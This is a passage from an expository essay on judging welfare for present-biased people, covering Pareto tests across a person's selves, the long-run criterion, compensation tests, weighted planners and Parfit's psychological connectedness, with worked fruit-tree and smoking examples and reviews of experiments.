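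The Pareto test and the long-run criterion turn out to be closely related. Let V(t) be long-run utility counted from day t onwards, so that V(1) = W. Then

V(t) = u(t) + δV(t+1)

U(t) = u(t) + βδV(t+1)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives V(t) = U(t) + δ(1−β)V(t+1). We can then replace V(t+1) in the same way, then V(t+2), and so on to the last day:

W = Σ (δ(1−β))^(t−1) U(t)

Long-run utility is therefore a weighted sum of the selves' own utilities, provided the selves are indifferent to the past. For the fruit owner, the weights on days 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0.6 and 0.36. Waiting gives 0.8 + 0.6 × 1.4 + 0.36 × 1 = 2, and eating early gives 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5 + 0 = 1. These are the same values of W as before.

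If β is below 1, every weight is positive, so a change that makes some self better off and none worse off must raise W. But W can also rise when some self loses. In the two-day tree, it rises by 1/2 although the day-1 self is worse off.

This link is trivial when there is a day-0 self with nothing to consume, because that self's utility is βδW and it would veto anything that lowered W. The weighted sum shows that the link holds even if nobody consults such a self, for example because the story begins with the first fruit already on the tree.

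A change that passes the Pareto test also passes the long-run test. Kang (2015), in *Welfare criteria for quasi-hyperbolic time preferences*, states this result as "efficiency by the Pareto criterion implies efficiency by the long-run criterion". The statement is false if an efficient path means one that no other path improves on. Eating early on the two-day tree is Pareto efficient, because the day-1 self likes it best, but it yields only half the W of waiting. The converse does hold for paths. A path with the highest possible W must be Pareto efficient, since any Pareto improvement on it would raise W.

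Kang and Wang (2019), in *Pareto criterion and long-term perspective criterion under myopic discounting*, make clear that changes are what matter. They extend the result to a wider class of discounting and conclude that Pareto-improving policies also improve the long-run measure. In the economic application in Kang (2021), *Pareto-improving tax policies under hyperbolic discounting*, consumption taxes, income subsidies or capital subsidies can raise both the selves' utilities and the utility of commitment.

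Someone who already accepts the long-run criterion will therefore get no new recommendations from the Pareto test. The test is more useful to someone who doubts that the planner should prevail, because it shows when they can accept the planner's advice without favoring the planner over the other selves.

### When an improvement exists

If the commitment plan fails the test, a more modest change may still pass. In *Liberal parentalism*, Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis ask when any change would pass. They imagine a parent who can direct a child whose preferences change over time, but they mean the argument to cover governments too.

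For a sophisticated child, they prove that a Pareto improvement almost always exists. The result holds for a generic set of preferences, as long as the child's choices vary smoothly and none of them is at the limit of what is possible. If the child's own path happened to be Pareto efficient, some slight change in preferences would make it inefficient. The two-day fruit tree doesn't contradict this result, because its owner faces an all-or-nothing choice.

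In their example, a child has to finish three units of a chore in three days. Doing x units takes x² hours, and the child enjoys the rest of the day as leisure. The child has β = 1/2 and δ = 1, and later selves remember past leisure at full value. The table shows how each self values three ways to divide the work, in hours of leisure. The equal division has the highest W.

| Units on days 1, 2 and 3 | Day-1 self | Day-2 self | Day-3 self |
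|---|---|---|---|
| Child left alone: 0.65, 0.78, 1.57 | 46.044 | 57.737 | 68.512 |
| Equal division: 1, 1, 1 | 46.000 | 57.500 | 69.000 |
| Parent's compromise: 0.78, 0.83, 1.39 | 46.080 | 57.737 | 68.768 |

The equal division fails because it makes the first two selves worse off. The compromise has the highest average utility among the paths that pass. The day-1 self does more work but gains the equivalent of about two minutes, because it knows that the day-2 self will also do more. The day-2 self is indifferent, and the day-3 self gains about fifteen minutes. In this example W equals the day-3 self's utility, because that self remembers everything at full value. The compromise therefore achieves slightly more than half of the possible gain in W.

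Naive children are harder to help. Suppose the day-1 self wrongly believes that its present bias will disappear tomorrow. It does 0.6 units and expects to do 1.2 on each of the other days. It values this path at 46.2 and prefers it to all others, so any other path the parent announced would disappoint it. Heifetz and colleagues show that no Pareto improvement exists here, even if the child thinks there is a 50% chance that the bias will persist. Telling the child the truth isn't a Pareto improvement either, because the news makes the day-1 self expect a worse path.

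This result depends on judging the day-1 self by what it expects. The child will actually do 0.6, 0.8 and 1.6 units, which is worth 46.04 by the day-1 self's preferences. The compromise is better than that for all three selves. The naive fruit owner is in the same position. On day 1 they expect (1/2, 0, 1), worth 0.9, so the gate's 0.8 looks like a loss, but it is a gain over the 0.7 they will actually get. I expect most people who care about how a life goes to compare against the actual outcome, but this requires the parent to overrule the child's forecast.

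Heifetz and colleagues keep the first comparison and relax the veto instead. They propose that the parent consider only paths that minimize the largest disappointment of any self. The naive child has one such path, which disappoints the first two selves equally and benefits the day-3 self by more than twice what either of them loses. The parent should then impose it only if, by the parent's own measure of overall welfare, it is better than leaving the child alone, as it is here.

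### Choices that never conflict

Bernheim and Rangel offer another cautious standard, based on choices rather than selves. One option is unambiguously chosen over another if the person never picks the second when the first is available, whatever the circumstances. If their choices conflict, the standard leaves the two options unranked. Bernheim and Rangel prove that this relation has no cycles and that no standard can rank more pairs of options without overruling something the person chooses.

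This criterion is even more cautious than the Pareto test. Over three days, all the fruit owner's selves prefer (0, 1, 1) to (1/2, 1/2, 0). But when the owner decides day by day, they end up with (1/2, 1/2, 0) even though (0, 1, 1) is available throughout, so the criterion leaves the two unranked.

For sophisticated people in the β-δ model, Bernheim and Rangel prove that path x is unambiguously chosen over path y exactly when

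u_x(1) + βδu_x(2) + (βδ)²u_x(3) + ... > U_y(1)

The left side is the utility of x discounted by βδ for every period of delay, and the right side is what y is worth to the first self. If the story starts on day 1, waiting gives a left side of 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.56, less than the 0.7 that eating early is worth to the day-1 self. Eating early gives a left side of 0.7, less than the 0.8 that waiting is worth to the same self. So neither path beats the other.

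The bias compounds because the formula has to allow for every way of arranging the decision, including those that tempt later selves. On day 2, the rest of the waiting plan is worth 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. The day-2 self would therefore accept slightly more than 1.4 that day in return for getting nothing on day 3. The day-1 self foresees this and values the plan at only about 0.4 × 1.4 = 0.56. It would lock in the actual path if it could, because it values that path at 0.7.

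Over long periods, this standard can rank very few options. With a daily β of 0.95 and δ = 1, a benefit thirty days away counts for about 21% of its value on the left side of the formula but 95% on the right. Bernheim and Rangel accept that the standard may help only with short-term matters such as procrastination, not with retirement. This limit comes from choices made in stages, which their earlier argument for the first self's plan depended on setting aside.

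### What a self feels about the past

The Pareto test ranks more than this, but only by assuming something about how each self feels about the past, which choices cannot reveal.

The chore provides an example. The day-2 self objects to the equal division because it remembers the extra work on day 1. If it were indifferent to the past, it would value the equal division at 34.5 and the child's own path at about 34.2, and would drop its objection. It would do the same amount of work on day 2 in either case. An observer could watch the child forever without learning whether the day-2 self had grounds for a veto. (The day-1 self would still object, as it has no past to remember.)

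Bernheim and Rangel point out that assuming indifference to the past also has a strange consequence. Suppose someone with no present bias eats nothing all week and saves a whole cake for Sunday. The Sunday self wants all of it and gets no benefit from anything eaten earlier, so it vetoes every other division. That makes the path Pareto efficient, however miserable the person was earlier in the week. The problem remains as β approaches 1 and present bias disappears, so the test doesn't turn into the ordinary standard of welfare.

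Caliendo and Findley respond by checking whether their results hold for different attitudes to the past. The fruit tree result holds at any γ below 1. In the three-day version, the day-2 self would have to care 1.8 times as much about a past pleasure as a present one to prefer eating early. The cake result depends on γ when the number of days is between the thresholds in the table. An economist judging a five-day version of the cake problem with β = 0.5 would need to know how much people value past pleasures, and could not infer this from what they eat.

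The link with W is more robust. With δ = 1 and the same γ for every past day, W is still a positively weighted sum of the selves' utilities as long as γ is below 1. Each self's weight is then (1 − β)/(1 − γ) times the weight on the one before, so all the selves count equally if γ = β. Different assumptions about memory change which improvements pass, but in this case no improvement that passes lowers W.

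### Vetoes and the status quo

Giving every self a veto favours whatever arrangement already exists. In the two-day tree example, the day-1 self vetoes installing the gate. If the gate is already there, the day-2 self vetoes removing it, because that self would lose a ripe fruit. The test therefore supports keeping the gate in a household that has one and not installing it in a household that doesn't, even if the two owners are identical. Heifetz and colleagues argue that once a parent can intervene, leaving the child alone is itself a decision and need not be morally neutral. The same is true of a regulator who can change a rule but leaves it in place.

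The verdict also depends on whether changes are judged separately or together. Suppose the three-day owner can lock up each fruit separately. Locking up only the first gives (0, 1.5, 0), since the owner eats a ripe fruit and an unripe one on day 2. The day-1 self values this at 0.6 and vetoes it. Locking up only the second gives (1/2, 0, 1), and the day-2 self vetoes that. Every self would welcome locking up both, but a legislature that voted on the locks one at a time would reject each of them.

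The test also does not show which of the changes that pass it is best. Over four days, all the selves prefer both the commitment plan (0, 1, 1, 1) and the day-1 self's favourite (1/2, 0, 1, 1) to what the owner actually does. But the day-1 self prefers its favourite to the plan, and the day-2 self prefers the plan, so the test cannot rank the two. On the long-run criterion, the plan scores 3 and the day-1 self's favourite scores 2.5.

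The most serious weakness is that the size of a loss makes no difference. Over two days, a loss of 0.1 for the day-1 self blocks a gain of 1 for the day-2 self, and would block a gain of 100 as long as the day-1 self still lost something. An economist who finds that unreasonable has to let one self's gain outweigh another's loss, or find a way for the winner to compensate the loser.

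## Weighing one self's gain against another's loss

An economist who wants to approve the two-day gate can ask whether the day-2 self, which gains 1, could compensate the day-1 self for its loss of 0.1. Alternatively, the economist can add the selves' utilities, either as they stand or after putting them on a common scale.

### Paying the self who loses

Suppose a neighbour lends the owner fruit worth x on day 1, and the owner repays the same amount on day 2. The owner eats the borrowed fruit and leaves their own behind the gate. The path is then (x, 1 − x), which the day-1 self values at x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.6x. At x = 1/6 this equals 0.5, the value of eating the unripe fruit, and the day-2 self gets 5/6 instead of nothing. With a slightly larger loan, both selves gain.

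The owner needs the neighbour because a later self has to pay an earlier one, which is possible only if a lender or a government advances the money. For payments in the other direction, the early self can simply save. The size of the loan also matters, because if the neighbour would lend against the whole ripe fruit, the day-1 self would let it ripen without any gate, borrow 1 and leave the day-2 self nothing.

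Economists often use a weaker test, the Kaldor-Hicks or compensation test. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. Rasmusen applies it to the smoker described earlier, who gets a pleasure of 1 in period 1 and suffers harm α in period 2. There is also a period 0, before the smoking. The smoker has the same income in each period and cannot borrow. They can save at interest rate r but are too impatient to do so.

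The period-2 self would pay up to α to prevent the smoking, which is worth α/(1 + r) in period 1. The period-1 self would lose a pleasure worth 1 by not smoking, so a deal is possible if α is greater than 1 + r. The period-1 self also cares about the period-2 self, but this doesn't change the threshold, because a period-2 self who pays α ends up as well off as if the smoking had happened.

Neither β nor δ appears in that condition. With β = 0.75, δ = 0.95 and an interest rate of 3%, the thresholds are:

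| Standard | Harm above which it rules out smoking |
|---|---|
| Smoker's own choice in period 1 | 1.40 |
| Long-run criterion | 1.05 |
| Compensation test, no borrowing | 1.03 |
| Compensation test, unlimited borrowing | 1.13 |

Without borrowing, the compensation test is stricter than the long-run criterion. It would stop even a smoker with β = 1 and δ = 0.5 from accepting a harm of 1.9, which the long-run planner allows. Rasmusen suggests this could justify protecting young and poor people in particular, because they often cannot borrow and would accept payment from their future selves if they could get it.

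If the smoker can borrow freely, the period-0 self spends all the later income and the period-2 self has nothing left to offer. Only the period-0 self can then pay for abstinence, and it will do so only if β is below 1. The result of the test therefore depends on which self controls the money. The test is also inconclusive for changes that only move consumption between selves. For example, a ban on borrowing helps the later selves and hurts the self that wants to borrow, and Rasmusen finds no exchange that would leave them all better off.

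Saving complicates compensation between selves, because a present self who is already saving has chosen to leave that money to the future self and doesn't want it back. In Rasmusen's example, the present self would give up smoking for $3,000 from a stranger, and the future self would pay $4,000 for it to quit. But the present self refuses the future self's money out of concern for the future self. Rasmusen therefore prefers to ask whether the winners would pay an outsider more to bring about the change than the losers would pay to prevent it.

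Hypothetical compensation is also a weak reason to impose a real loss. Rasmusen imagines that Smith has a dog but would prefer a cat, while Jones has a cat but would prefer a dog. Swapping would help both. But if Smith sends over the dog and Jones sends nothing back, both are worse off, because Smith has lost a dog and Jones has a dog and a cat that fight. Similarly, if nobody lends the fruit owner anything, the day-1 self loses 0.1. Rasmusen suspects the test appeals to people because they think a large gain matters more than a small loss. If so, one might as well compare the gain and the loss directly.

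### A planner who counts every point of view

Caplin and Leahy (2000), in *The Social Discount Rate*, imagine a planner who maximises a weighted sum of U(t) over every period of a person's life. They call the usual practice of counting only the first self's utility the "dictatorship of the present".

Caplin and Leahy's argument applies even to people without present bias, because a later self may still wish an earlier one had saved more. The selves would agree completely only if the person cared more about past pleasures than present ones. In Caplin and Leahy's example, a thirty-year-old would have to care more about an apple eaten at age three than about one eaten today.

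Suppose the planner gives the first self a weight of 1 and the second self a weight of w, and the second self ignores the past. The planner then maximises

[u(1) + δu(2)] + w × u(2) = u(1) + (δ + w)u(2)

The person gives period 2 a weight of δ, and the planner gives it δ + w. The planner is more patient because both selves care about consumption in period 2, but only the first cares about consumption in period 1. If the second self also cares about the past, the difference shrinks. The same reasoning holds over many periods, and the abstract of the published version, *The social discount rate*, describes private choices as "the most short-sighted Pareto optimum". A present-biased person can do worse than this. For example, the fruit owner's actual path over three days is not Pareto optimal.

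A small weight on later selves has a large effect. With δ = 0.95, weighting all selves equally would make consumption in period 2 count 1.95 times as much as consumption in period 1. The planner can make consumption count equally in every period by giving each later self only a twentieth of the first self's weight.

For the two-day fruit tree, equal weights give waiting a score of 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 and eating early a score of 0.5. The planner approves the gate if the day-2 self has more than a tenth of the day-1 self's weight. Over three days, the scores are 3.2 and 1.2. The long-run criterion, W, is also a weighted sum of the selves' utilities.

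But respecting the selves' unanimous preferences doesn't determine how patient the planner should be. Feng and Ke (2018), in *Supplement to “Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto”*, work out which constant discount factors are compatible with respecting them. For the fruit owner, their method allows any factor above 0.4 over two days and any factor above about 0.73 over three days. The lower limit approaches δ as the horizon grows and there is no upper limit, so someone who wants to use exactly δ needs a further reason.

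Caplin and Leahy don't settle on one set of weights. Equal weights seem fair over a finite life, but over an infinite future they make any single period negligible. Caplin and Leahy also suggest studying how people choose when acting in someone else's interest. Another possibility is to base the weights on how psychologically connected the selves are.

The planner may also seem to count the same pleasure several times. Whether this is a mistake depends on what U(t) means. On a view that Caplin and Leahy trace to Jevons, U(t) measures how happy the person is at time t, including anticipation and memory, so a person who looks forward to a ripe fruit does enjoy it more than once. On the view they trace to Samuelson, only current consumption gives pleasure, and U(t) represents only how the self at t ranks paths. The extra weight on later days then reflects the selves' opinions, not additional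 happiness.

Caplin and Leahy report that Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin would ignore those opinions and count only what each self experiences. With δ = 1, that gives W for the fruit owner. Caplin and Leahy object that this separates welfare entirely from what people choose. The objection is weaker for a present-biased person, whose choices already conflict. Kahneman and colleagues' approach seems better if the aim is to measure how good a life is to live.

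### Giving every self the same scale

A planner who adds utilities has to assume that one unit of utility is worth the same to every self. Observing choices cannot confirm this, because multiplying all the day-1 self's utilities by 11 would leave its choices unchanged. But its loss from the gate would become 1.1, and the planner would reject the gate.

In *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Peitler and Schlag propose a rule for setting the scale. Each self's worst option on the menu scores 0 and its best scores 1, and the planner adds the scores. They show that this is the only rule that meets a set of conditions adapted from Arrow's work on voting, including respecting unanimous preferences and treating everyone alike.

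In the two-day example, the day-1 self scores waiting 0 and eating early 1, while the day-2 self does the opposite. The result is a tie. Over three days, there are four possible paths:

| Path | Day-1 self | Day-2 self | Day-3 self | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait both times: (0, 1, 1) | 0.67 | 0.91 | 1 | 2.58 |
| Eat only the first early: (1/2, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Eat only the second early: (0, 1.5, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
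| Eat both early: (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.42 |

The two-day tie exposes a weakness of scaling, which turns a loss of 0.1 and a gain of 1 into the same number. With only two options, the rule is a majority vote, because every self with a preference gives a score of 1 to one option and 0 to the other. Counting the day-0 self would break the tie in favour of the gate, by 2 to 1.

Adding an option can also break it. Suppose the owner could throw the fruit away. The day-1 self's scale would then run from 0 to 0.5, so waiting would score 0.8 with that self, and 1.8 in total against 1 for eating early. Suppose instead that the new option is to feed the tree on day 1, at a loss of 0.4, to get a fruit worth 2 on day 2. Eating early would then beat waiting by 1 to 0.5. Neither new option changes how good it is to wait or to eat early.

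Peitler and Schlag discuss an example from Pearce that shows how serious this can be. Under one option, four children get 1,001 toys each and a fifth dies of an illness. Under the other, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. If these are the only options on the menu, the scaled sum is 4 for the extra toys and 1 for the cure. For such cases they offer a second rule, which scales each person's utility over everything that could happen in the setting. Under this rule, if any of the children could have died, one more toy hardly affects the total.

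Peitler and Schlag recommend the wider scale for policymaking, although they use the menu-based rule for a person's selves. A regulator deciding about gates would do better with the wider scale, because small losses would still count as small. But someone has to decide what counts as possible, and they warn that a planner free to tailor the context could justify almost any choice.

When the menu-based rule is used to divide a fixed stock of consumption across days, it recommends consuming more as time passes. Each day's consumption counts for that day's self and for every earlier self who looks forward to it, so consumption on later days benefits more selves. Later selves also have fewer days left to enjoy, so their best option gives them less utility, and the rule's scaling therefore gives each unit of their utility more weight.

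This pattern depends on the menu. For the four paths in the table, the rule weights the three days at 3.33, 2.24 and 2.70. The first day gets the most weight because the day-1 self has little at stake, so scaling magnifies its preferences.

Peitler and Schlag recommend their rule partly on the grounds that long-run utility, W, violates the Pareto principle. But their proof covers only β = 1, where W is the first self's utility. With δ = 1, for example, the day-1 self is indifferent between (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the day-2 self prefers (0, 1). The Pareto principle favours (0, 1), but W is 1 for both paths. If β is below 1 and selves ignore the past, every Pareto improvement raises W, as Feng and Ke also show. So their objection doesn't apply to present-biased people, for whom economists devised the long-run criterion.

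### What the answers depend on

All three methods compare selves. The compensation test uses money, which favours a self with plenty of it. Caplin and Leahy's planner needs comparable units of utility, although they argue that the case for giving later consumption more weight requires only a dislike of dictatorship. Scaling assumes that the difference between the worst and best outcomes matters equally to every self. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) faces the same problem when designing artificial agents and regards the choice of a common scale as a normative question.

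Comparing one person's selves over a few days is easier than comparing different people. The fruit owner has the same tastes on both days, so we can reasonably assume that a ripe fruit is about as good to eat on either day. That assumption is less safe over decades, because people's tastes and health change.

Attitudes to the past can matter even more. Suppose a person divides a cake over two days, with δ = 1, and gets utility √c from eating an amount c. (The logarithm used for the earlier cake would make an empty plate infinitely bad, so there would be no worst score to set to 0.) The table shows the share that each method assigns to day 1:

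| Method | β = 0.4, past ignored | β = 0.4, past counted in full | β = 1, past ignored | β = 1, past counted in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's own choice | 86% | 86% | 50% | 50% |
| Long-run criterion | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Planner with equal weights | 34% | 67% | 20% | 50% |
| Scaled utilities | 31% | 70% | 15% | 50% |

The table has no row for the compensation test because dividing the cake differently only moves consumption between selves. For the present-biased person, the scaled rule assigns 31% of the cake to day 1 if the day-2 self ignores the past and 70% if it values past pleasures fully. We can't tell from the person's choices which figure is right. Even for someone with no present bias, who would split the cake equally, the rule assigns 85% to day 2 if the day-2 self ignores the past.

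The verdict on the two-day gate is less sensitive to how much the day-2 self values the memory of the unripe fruit. If it values the memory fully, it gains 0.5 from the gate instead of 1. A planner who weights both selves equally still approves the gate, as would any planner who gives the day-2 self more than a fifth of the day-1 self's weight. The scaled rule still gives a tie.

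## Weighting selves by psychological connectedness

A planner who adds up the selves' utilities has to decide how much weight to give each self. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a reason to weight them unequally. In his view, part of what links a person to their own future is a matter of degree, and it can be rational for them to care less about a future they are less closely linked to.

### From connectedness to concern

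Psychological connectedness consists of direct links between a person's mind at one time and their mind at another. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, gives the example of seeing a red car in the morning and remembering it in the afternoon. A person also creates a link by carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a belief, desire or character trait. People keep most of these links overnight and lose many over decades.

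In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) distinguishes connectedness from continuity, which is a chain of strong connections. An old man may share few memories or aims with the boy he once was, but each day of his life connects strongly with the next. He is therefore fully continuous with the boy but only weakly connected to him.

Parfit first claims that being the same person over time consists only in physical and psychological relations of this kind, with no "deep further fact". He then imagines dividing into two people, Lefty and Righty, who both have his memories and character. Parfit (1982) observed that most people feel such cases must have an all-or-nothing answer about who is who. But he cannot be both people, and nothing makes him one rather than the other, so he concludes that he would be neither. Yet his relation to each would be as good as ordinary survival. What matters in survival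 must therefore be connectedness and continuity, which he would have with both Lefty and Righty, rather than identity.

Henry Sidgwick held that a rational person should care as much about their feelings a year from now as about their feelings in the next minute, if they could predict both equally well. Parfit replies that psychological connectedness is one of a person's two grounds for special concern about their future. Connectedness weakens over long periods, and he argues that it cannot be irrational to care less when one of the grounds for caring is weaker. On this view, someone can rationally care less about a day of pain in forty years than about the same pain tomorrow because the connection is weaker, though not merely because the pain is later.

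This last step is the easiest to dispute. Parfit once argued for it by saying that if a relation comes in degrees, its importance may too. He withdrew that argument after Shelly Kagan pointed out that it assumed what it was meant to prove, since connectedness might be an exception. He still thought the conclusion was right, and compared connectedness to friendship and kinship, which people reasonably treat as less important when they are weaker.

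### Imprudence as a wrong to someone

Parfit's main example is a boy who starts to smoke, knowing but hardly caring that it may make him suffer greatly fifty years later. The boy isn't irrational if he discounts his old age no more steeply than his weak connection to it warrants. Parfit admits that his theory still needs an account of what makes a discount rate too steep.

But he thinks we should criticise the boy on moral grounds. The boy treats his future self rather like a stranger, and it is wrong to expose a stranger to a painful early death for the sake of small pleasures. One could object to the smoking simply because it increases total suffering, whoever bears it, or because people have special obligations to their future selves, as they do to their children or patients. Future selves, like future generations, have no vote and cannot defend themselves.

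Parfit thinks this strengthens the case for paternalism, because we claim a right to stop serious wrongdoing but not, generally, to stop people acting irrationally. He still cautions that people do better to learn from their own mistakes, and that outsiders find it harder to tell what is a mistake.

Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, turns the idea into a duty that doesn't require weighting the selves. The present self must protect what any later self would need to pursue its own values, such as health and an adequate education. A young athlete may specialise in sport, but should get enough other schooling to pursue something else later. This duty rules out smoking. It would permit the fruit owner to eat an unripe fruit, because they could still live however they like the next day.

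### The fruit owner and the smoker

To turn connectedness into a standard of welfare, one can score a path as

u(now) + c(1)u(1 period later) + c(2)u(2 periods later) + ...

where c(k) is the person's connectedness with themselves k periods later, from 0 to 1. The formula leaves out both β and δ. If people discount the future partly because they feel unconnected to it, keeping δ as well would count that reason twice.

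Parfit concludes that a person may rationally do what they know is worse for them, but that it is still worse for them. Weighting selves by connectedness when judging welfare requires a further assumption, which Parfit does not make, that a benefit contributes less to someone's good the less connected they are to the self who receives it.

Nobody has an agreed way to count connections, but ratings give a rough idea of the size of the weights. Bartels and Rips (2010), in *Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice*, asked students to rate how connected some fictional 20-year-olds were to their later selves, where 100 meant exactly the same. The averages were 83 to 88 for five years ahead and 32 to 47 for thirty-five years ahead. If connectedness falls by a steady 15% every five years, it reaches 0.85 after five years and 0.32 after thirty-five, which is close to the lower end of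 those ratings. The weights at other delays would then be:

| Delay | Connectedness | Largest later harm worth accepting for a pleasure of 1 now |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.9999 | 1.0001 |
| 1 week | 0.9994 | 1.0006 |
| 1 year | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| 5 years | 0.85 | 1.18 |
| 20 years | 0.52 | 1.92 |
| 50 years | 0.20 | 5.08 |

On day 1, the fruit owner can have 0.5 now or 1 tomorrow. With a weight of 0.9999 on tomorrow, waiting is far better. Connectedness would justify β = 0.4 only if the owner lost 60% of their connections overnight, every night. At the rate in the table, the fruit would have to take more than 21 years to ripen before eating it unripe was better by this standard. The standard therefore supports the day-0 plan, and it supports the locked gate whether we look at two days or three. Parfit expected this, and wrote that his discount rate "will seldom apply over the near future".

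The smoker's case is different. Suppose smoking gives the boy a pleasure of 1 and will do him 3 units of harm in fifty years. With δ = 1, the long-run criterion rules it out. With a weight of 0.2 on old age, the harm counts for 0.6, so the connectedness standard lets him smoke. If the harm were 10, it would count for 2, and the connectedness standard would rule smoking out too. *Age Differences in Self-Continuity in the German Socioeconomic Panel* (Loeckenhoff and Gerstorf, 2020) cites evidence that people feel more continuous with their other selves as they get older. If those feelings are accurate, the standard is most permissive when people are young, which is when they tend to start smoking.

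In the table, connectedness works like an ordinary discount factor δ of about 0.97 a year. It might therefore give a reason, which the long-run criterion lacks, for keeping δ while discarding β. But it would justify a person's discounting through δ only to the extent that their loss of connections explains it.

### Whose connectedness counts

These figures use only the boy's connectedness to the old man. Suppose the old man's view counts as well, and he cares about his youth as much as the boy cares about his old age, with a weight of 0.2. The boy scores smoking at 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the old man scores it at 0.2 − 3 = −2.8. The total is −2.4, so smoking now fails the standard. The connectedness discount disappears because the two selves together give each period a weight of 1.2.

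With more than two periods, counting every self can give the middle of life the most weight, merely because it has a neighbour on each side. If a life consists of youth, middle age and old age, with a connectedness of 0.4 between neighbouring stages and 0.2 between the first and last, the total weights are 1.6, 1.8 and 1.6.

Parfit's argument is about what the chooser may care about, which favours weighting selves by their connectedness to the chooser. But a regulator is no more connected to the boy than to the old man he will become. So the boy's weak connection to his old age may excuse his own neglect of it, but it doesn't obviously give anyone else a reason to care less about it. This seems to me the main difficulty with using the standard to judge policy.

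### How the weights can create a new conflict

Connectedness weights can also produce the kind of reversal that made present bias a problem, but not if all connections decay at the same constant rate. In that case, the relative weight of any two dates stays the same as those dates approach, as it does with δ. A single upheaval doesn't cause a reversal either, as long as it removes the same share of connections regardless of when they were formed.

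But Ahmed points out that some connections probably last longer than others. In his example, memories and character traits each get half the weight, and a person loses 50% of their remaining memories and 20% of their remaining traits each day. These rates are unrealistically fast, but they make the arithmetic easy. The person's connectedness is 0.65 after one day and 0.445 after two. Seen from today, the day after tomorrow counts 68% as much as tomorrow, but when tomorrow comes, the day after it will count only 65% as much.

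With those weights, the fruit owner would still wait for the original fruit, since 0.65 is more than 0.5. If the unripe fruit were worth 0.67, however, the owner would plan on day 0 to wait, because 0.445 is more than 0.67 × 0.65 = 0.436. On day 1 they would break that plan and eat the fruit, even without β, because 0.67 is more than 0.65.

Ahmed argues that such a person can be exploited, and illustrates this with more extreme figures. Alice expects 60 units of well-being on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday, she values a unit on Thursday at 0.8 of one on Wednesday, so she gives up 20 on Wednesday for 30 more on Thursday. By Tuesday, she values a unit on Thursday at only 0.2 of one on Wednesday, so she gives up 40 on Thursday for 10 more on Wednesday. The two trades leave her with 50 on each day instead of 60.

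Giving continuity separate weight, as Parfit's view suggests, doesn't remove the inconsistency. Suppose continuity makes up half of a person's concern and never fades, while the other half falls by 15% every five years. Delaying a benefit by five years then multiplies its value by 0.925 if the delay begins now, and by 0.931 if it begins in five years. At realistic rates like these, the inconsistency is slight and affects only very close decisions. Ahmed's objection is therefore stronger as evidence that the weights are untidy than as evidence that they would do much harm. Still, when the verdicts at two dates differ, someone has to choose between them, and the standard doesn't determine which date to use.

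### Whether people discount this way

Whether people actually care less about futures they feel less connected to is a separate question. In a dissertation, *Discounting, Time Preference, and Identity*, Frederick set out to estimate how much discounting the argument from identity might justify. In a later study, as Bartels and Rips describe it, Frederick (2003) asked people to rate how similar they were to their selves at various dates, and to say how much money on each date would be worth as much to them as $100 tomorrow. At any given delay, those who felt more similar to their future selves were hardly more patient.

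Bartels and Rips asked 39 students similar questions, but compared different intervals within each student's life. Students discounted more steeply over the intervals in which they expected to change most, with a median correlation of −0.65 between patience and the drop in connectedness. When Bartels and Rips compared students with one another, as Frederick had, they also found little correlation. They acknowledge that the within-person result is weak evidence, because anything that changes quickly at first and slowly later would correlate with patience in the same way.

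Bartels and Rips therefore turned to fictional characters. Each character went through one major change, such as a religious conversion or a return from a war zone, in 10, 20 or 30 years, and students chose when the character should receive money. Rated connectedness fell by 35 points over a decade with a major change and by 8 points over other decades. On a four-point scale of patience, students averaged 2.86 for the decades with a major change and 3.18 for the others. A further study used events meant not to affect how much the character wanted the money or how likely the character was to get it. The averages were closer, at 2.96 and 3.11, but the difference was still statistically significant.

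Bartels and Urminsky (2011), in *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, tried to change how connected people felt to their futures. They had 141 students who were a week or two from graduating read either that graduation radically changes a person's identity or that identity stays stable. The students then chose between a $120 gift certificate in a week and a larger one in a year, with a chance of receiving one of their choices. Those who read that identity changes wanted an average of $67 extra to wait, compared with $51 for the others.

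Bartels and Urminsky ran a second experiment with 118 young adults to test whether people who expect to change are less patient because they don't know what they will want. Some had to pick a shop for their certificate in advance, and others could pick when it became usable. Being able to choose later made people more patient, but feeling unconnected reduced patience by a similar amount in both groups.

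In another experiment, Bartels and Urminsky estimated β and δ separately. They asked 71 adults how easily they could think of reasons why their identity would stay stable over the next year. They asked one group about two reasons and the other about ten, which are harder to think of and so made that group doubt its stability. Estimated δ for the year was 0.82 in the first group and 0.70 in the second. Present bias did not differ detectably, but the sample was small enough to miss a modest effect. These results fit the earlier arithmetic, in which connectedness matters over years but not overnight.

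Bartels and Urminsky also measured connectedness in 57 students without trying to change it, and tested their patience three weeks later. The correlation was 0.29. They describe a 2009 finding by Hershfield and colleagues that people whose brains responded more similarly to thoughts of their present and future selves discounted money less. In other work by the same group, people with more savings and property rated themselves as more similar to the person they would be in ten years. Neither of these two correlations shows which came first, and someone with a house and a pension may have good reason to expect a stable life.

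More recent researchers measure different things. *A test of a triadic conceptualization of future self-identification* reviewed 71 articles, of which 26 measured similarity or connectedness. Others measured how vividly people imagine their future selves or how much they like them. The questionnaire in *The effect of future self-continuity on intertemporal decision making* combines all three into one score, so a person can score highly by liking a future self they barely resemble. According to Urminsky and Bartels, the number of shared features is not always the best guide to how continuous people judge someone to be. These scores therefore can't simply be used as the weights in a standard based on Parfit's connections.

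### Whether they may

Bartels and Urminsky say their claims are strictly descriptive. They suggest that impatience due to low connectedness might be justified if the person is right about how much they will change.

Their experiments show why that condition matters. Considering ten reasons instead of two lowered the estimated δ from 0.82 to 0.70, even though it doesn't change how much of a person's character will stay the same over the year. If felt connectedness set the weights, a lender could make an expensive loan look better for borrowers by first asking them a difficult question about themselves. The standard therefore has to use actual connectedness, which is much harder to observe.

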